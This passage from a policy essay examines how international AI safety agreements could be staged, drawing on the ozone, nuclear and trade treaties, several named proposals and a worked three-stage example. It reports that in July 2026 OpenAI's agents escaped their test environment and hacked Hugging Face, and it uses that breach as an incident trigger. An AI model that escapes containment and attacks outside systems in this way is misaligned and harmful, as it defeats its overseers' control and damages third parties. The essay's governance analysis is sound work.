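The eighteen rows also contain fewer than eighteen independent cases. Seven of the agreements are between the United States and China, and six of those came out of four meetings between Trump and Xi. When the two leaders wanted better relations, they made progress on trade, AI and military contacts together, so good relations between them may have caused all three. The table also lists mainly what governments agreed on. A full test would include the proposals they rejected, many of which they never made public.

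The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, which may provide the next useful evidence. If it lapses and the two governments keep using the incident channel, cooperation on AI risk depends less on trade than the economic-first school supposes. If they abandon both, it will be hard to tell whether losing the truce ended the cooperation on AI or a wider quarrel ended both.

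## How can agreement in one domain be made to lead to the next?

Most AI agreements since 2023 do not commit anyone to a further step. If spillover works, pressure from companies and officials will eventually produce one. Governments that do not want to rely on that pressure can write later steps into the first agreement, as treaties on other subjects have done in several ways.

### Framework treaties and review dates

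In a framework convention, states agree on an aim and a procedure and leave the detailed duties to later treaties, called protocols. The best-known success, the Vienna Convention of March 1985 on protecting the ozone layer, committed states to little more than research and cooperation. Two months later, British scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica. The negotiators already had a forum, and by September 1987 they had agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required cuts in the chemicals responsible.

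A framework can also produce a weak protocol. States adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and its Kyoto Protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol and China had no emissions target under it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews similar proposals for AI. The legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas propose that the framework itself name the planned protocols and set a timetable for negotiating them, so that it does not stay vague. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes one instrument with annexes, covering both tests of frontier models and fairer access to AI. This broad package could attract many signatures, but a government that mainly wants access might accept that part and delay the tests.

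Review dates make governments return to a subject, but the voting rule largely determines whether they can change anything when they meet. Under the Montreal Protocol, members reassess the required cuts in ozone-depleting substances at least every four years, and a two-thirds vote can tighten existing cuts for everyone without new ratifications. Members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meet for a review every five years, but they work by consensus, and the conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document.

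Limits on training compute need much more frequent review. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues cover range from revising them at a yearly meeting of governments to revising them every couple of months. Parliaments cannot ratify changes that quickly, so governments would have to let a technical body adjust the limits.

### Triggers

A trigger starts the next step when a particular event occurs. The leaders' call of September 2026 suggests one for AI. The leaders asked UN members to consider an institution that would bring governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). But the call does not define the thresholds, as reported in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

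Somebody also has to decide that the event has occurred, and they may refuse to, as the coal and steel governments refused to recognise a "manifest crisis" in 1959. The World Health Organization decides whether there is a health emergency. Its expert committee was divided over the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and the organisation declared an emergency a week later. Many governments still did little until March, because the declaration did not oblige them to take specific measures.

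Capabilities are difficult to measure. Scholefield and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. It may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests a randomised trial comparing novices who use the model with novices who don't. This would be slow and expensive, but a government would find the result harder to dismiss.

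Incidents are easier to recognise. Singapore, the EU and other nations made their call for control after several incidents from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). However, if an incident triggers the next step, a government that dislikes that step has a reason to hide incidents. Adding a fixed date weakens that reason, because hiding an incident can then only delay the step until that date.

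### Linked subjects and conditional benefits

Issue linkage makes agreement on one matter conditional on agreement on another. In the world trade talks of 1986 to 1994, developing countries accepted stricter rules on patents and copyright, partly in return for better access to markets for textiles and farm goods. Governments had to accept nearly the whole package to join the new World Trade Organization. They used the same method in the Doha Round, which began in 2001, but by 2008 a dispute over farm trade had stalled most of the package. If AI safety were linked to trade, a trade dispute could stall it too, just as the United States paused its technology deal with Britain over unrelated trade barriers.

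Under a more precise form of linkage, states grant a benefit only after proof of compliance. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, the United States and the EU lifted sanctions in January 2016, once international inspectors had confirmed that Iran had dismantled enough equipment. But in 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions, although the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed those limits the following year.

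Conditional benefits depend on the supplier's reliability as well as the recipient's. Leicht's *The Moonshot* finds growing evidence that the United States is too volatile for other countries to depend on for frontier AI. A government that shares this view may prefer building its own models to accepting inspections in exchange for American ones. Suppliers could reassure it by promising to cut off access only after an independent body had found a violation, though such a promise did not save the nuclear agreement with Iran.

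Some general evidence supports attaching economic benefits to safety rules. Scholefield and colleagues cite a study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties have been more effective when they deal with trade or finance and include enforcement.

### A secretariat that can propose the next step

One treaty often fails to lead to another because nobody has the job of drafting the next one. The European Economic Community solved this by giving the European Commission an almost exclusive right to propose laws. The governments still decided, but they usually needed unanimity to amend a proposal, so the Commission's draft had a good chance of surviving.

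The power to combine issues can also provoke resistance. In 1965 the Commission combined farm payments, which France wanted, with an independent income for the Community and more influence for the European Parliament. President de Gaulle objected, and France stayed away from Council meetings for seven months. The settlement in January 1966 left each government with an informal veto over questions it considered very important.

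Belfield recommends a permanent secretariat for the AI summits, because each host government now supplies its own. It would continue work between summits and check whether companies had kept their promises. The host would still lead it, and Belfield does not give it a right to propose rules. A modest addition would be to let the secretariat put one draft to a vote each year. Governments could still reject the draft, but they would have to do so openly.

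### Which states should begin?

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* that a few committed states should begin and admit others later. If every state takes part from the start, the reluctant ones weaken the rules. A small group can set demanding rules first, and later applicants then decide whether to join on those terms.

Suppose seven states want model testing with strictness levels of 9, 8, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and any change needs a two-thirds majority. If all seven begin with no rules and tighten them one point at a time, they stop at 4, because only four of the seven want to go to 5. If the three strictest begin alone, they reach 8. If they then admit the others one by one, from the strictest to the most lenient, the level falls only to 7. Four of the seven members want to lower it further, but they need five votes.

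Under a simple majority, both routes end at 5, so the voting rule matters as well as the order. A state that prefers level 1 will join at 7 only if membership brings it something valuable. Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that a group can grow without weakening its rules if it lets members accept different levels of obligation.

The Montreal Protocol required wide participation at the start and later gave more states a reason to join. It could not take effect until states responsible for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals had joined. Members also restricted trade with non-members. China and India joined after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries comply.

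The United States was an early supporter of the Montreal Protocol and a leading producer of the chemicals it restricted. In AI, the governments most willing to accept strict rules control little of the frontier. The United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, compared with 13 from the rest of the world, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. A club that excluded both countries would have missed about 85% of that year's leading models. A club that excluded only China could cover most of the frontier, but its members might refuse burdensome limits that didn't bind their main rival.

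The September call was for mandatory tests and independent evaluation, but the United States and China did not sign it, and neither Britain nor France was among the original signatories. Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership, is led by the United States, the leading AI power. In November 2026 ten of its members signed a declaration that sets up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security (Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026)), but none of the four groups is specifically about testing models for safety.

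A smaller club could still do useful work. The British AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos in April 2026 under its agreements with companies, and ministers then offered to share its methods with France, Germany and Canada (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). By October Britain was also considering a law on reporting serious incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). These states could make testing and incident reporting conditions for selling models in their markets. If they relied only on voluntary agreements, a company or the American government could end their access to the models.

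### Three staged plans for AI

| | Belfield's four institutions | Conditional safety treaty | Multinational development |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting members** | The United States and its allies | Must include the United States and China | Middle-sized powers, without the United States or China |
| **What comes first** | National rules for large training runs | Incident reports, security audits and duties for cloud companies | Shared computers, researchers and data |
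| **What opens the next stage** | Mostly experience, without fixed triggers; certified safeguards open access to chips | Stronger public and official concern leads to a treaty | No formal stages |
| **Where defence enters** | Security concerns shape the whole plan; arms-control checks come last | Ideally, military models are covered from the start | Military strength is one of the benefits for members |

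Belfield proposes four institutions. National rules would require companies to assess the risks of a large training run before starting it, improve their security, report on large data centres and eventually get approval to release a model. An international agency would then harmonise these rules and monitor companies and data centres, whereas under jurisdictional certification an international body would mainly check states. The agency would begin with shared tests and published documents, and try inspections only later.

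The third institution, a Secure Chips Agreement, follows the part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards. Members would first register advanced chips, and Belfield thinks registration could begin with reports from only six companies. They would then audit the chips' owners and add security features to the hardware, and finally refuse large quantities of chips to states the agency had not certified. The threat of refusal could last because buyers need new chips every few years.

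The last institution is a joint project in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models. It would begin with a pilot and gradually absorb private projects by getting the newest chips first. Belfield compares it with the programme that built the F-35 fighter, and expects the United States to make the main decisions. The project would negotiate monitoring with adversaries only at the end. He argues that a joint project would frighten them less than a purely American one, because allies would make a secret attack harder to plan. But China would see its rivals pool their resources for years before it received any formal reassurance.

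Some of the conditions that Belfield's plan depends on have disappeared since he wrote it in September 2024. He could then describe frontier regulation as American policy, but President Trump has since revoked the executive order behind it. The plan also needs chip controls that reward countries for regulating AI safety, and American controls do not do this.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional safety treaty with a compute threshold above which public AI institutes would test a model during its development. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to pause the work. Unlike the MIRI draft, the treaty would let large training runs continue while the risk remained acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues think incident reports should come early because people often respond more to visible harm than to predictions.

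The condition depends on an institute's willingness to stop its own country's leading company. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections, but they leave enforcement to governments and do not define an unacceptable risk. The starting threshold is also open to dispute, as the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference.

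**Multinational development.** *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries such as Canada, France, Germany and Japan begin by building models together and sharing the cost, with different levels of participation for founding members and research partners. Development comes first because it would give members more influence over international rules, as well as reliable models of their own.

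Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost about $20.6 billion. In the data Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Planned European data centres would narrow the gap but would still need American-designed chips.

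The case for recruiting talent is also weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China, but this includes people who left years ago and may not want to return. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers cannot match the United States or China in every part of AI and should not cut valuable partnerships. A narrower project on reliable models might be easier to afford but would bring less influence over the rules for the most capable systems.

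### A three-stage agreement

The following example, with invented numbers, combines several of these devices in one agreement. The United States, China and ten other states join the first stage, and drafts of the later stages are attached as annexes.

| | Incident reporting | Shared testing | Inspected compute limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obligation** | Developers report stolen weights, escapes from tests and serious harm to their government within 72 hours; it warns the other members within another 48 | Before release, institutes from three members test each large model for dangerous capabilities; all members accept the joint result | Nobody may start a training run above the limit without a licence, whether it is civilian or military |
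| **Evidence required** | Results of surprise drills; comparison with reports from victims | Separate results from each institute; regular checks using a model with known abilities | A register of chips, random checks and visits to the largest data centres |
| **Trigger for the next stage** | An incident harms people or systems in two member states, or two years pass | Two of the three institutes find that a model exceeds the agreed danger level, or three years pass | None; a technical body revises the limit every six months |
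| **If a party refuses** | It loses access to detailed reports but still gets urgent warnings | Its developers need separate approval in each market | Members stop selling it advanced chips; if the United States or China refuses to ratify, the limits do not begin |

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how the first trigger would work. OpenAI would tell the US government, which would warn the other members. If the breach had also harmed a company in Japan, testing would become binding on every member that did not object within 90 days. States already update the main treaty on ship safety similarly, through amendments that take effect unless enough members object. A member could refuse testing and stay in the reporting system, which should make governments less afraid to join.

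Requiring two out of three institutes to rate a model as dangerous, rather than relying on one, makes it less likely that the final stage will open by mistake. Suppose each institute wrongly rates 5% of safe models as dangerous and catches 80% of dangerous ones. If 20 safe models are tested in a year, relying on one institute gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The two-out-of-three rule reduces that to about 14% and raises the share of dangerous models caught to about 90%. These figures hold only if the institutes make independent mistakes, so they should not all use the same tests.

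Compute limits are too demanding for states to adopt simply by not objecting. The trigger would therefore oblige each government to put the text to its parliament within six months. The limits would take effect once states with 90% of the world's AI compute had ratified. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% and China about 15%, so both would have to ratify. A requirement of 80% would let the United States and the EU begin, but would leave China outside. Strict conditions for entry into force can also block a treaty for decades. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force.

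The final stage would fully cover defence. An exemption for military training runs would let a government avoid the limit by relabelling a project as military, so inspectors would need to account for every large group of chips. They would not need to know a model's purpose or read its weights. Companies may still resist, and Belfield recalls that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because it feared losing trade secrets.

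Inspections should happen routinely. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a surprise inspection of another, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because such a request is a public accusation. If inspections were scheduled at random, no government would have to request one.

The chip penalty would work against most countries but less well against the two most important ones, because the United States designs the leading chips and China already faces restrictions on buying them. If either country ratified and later broke the compute limit, the agreement could let the others suspend theirs after 90 days. Incident reporting and testing would continue, because neither depends on those limits.
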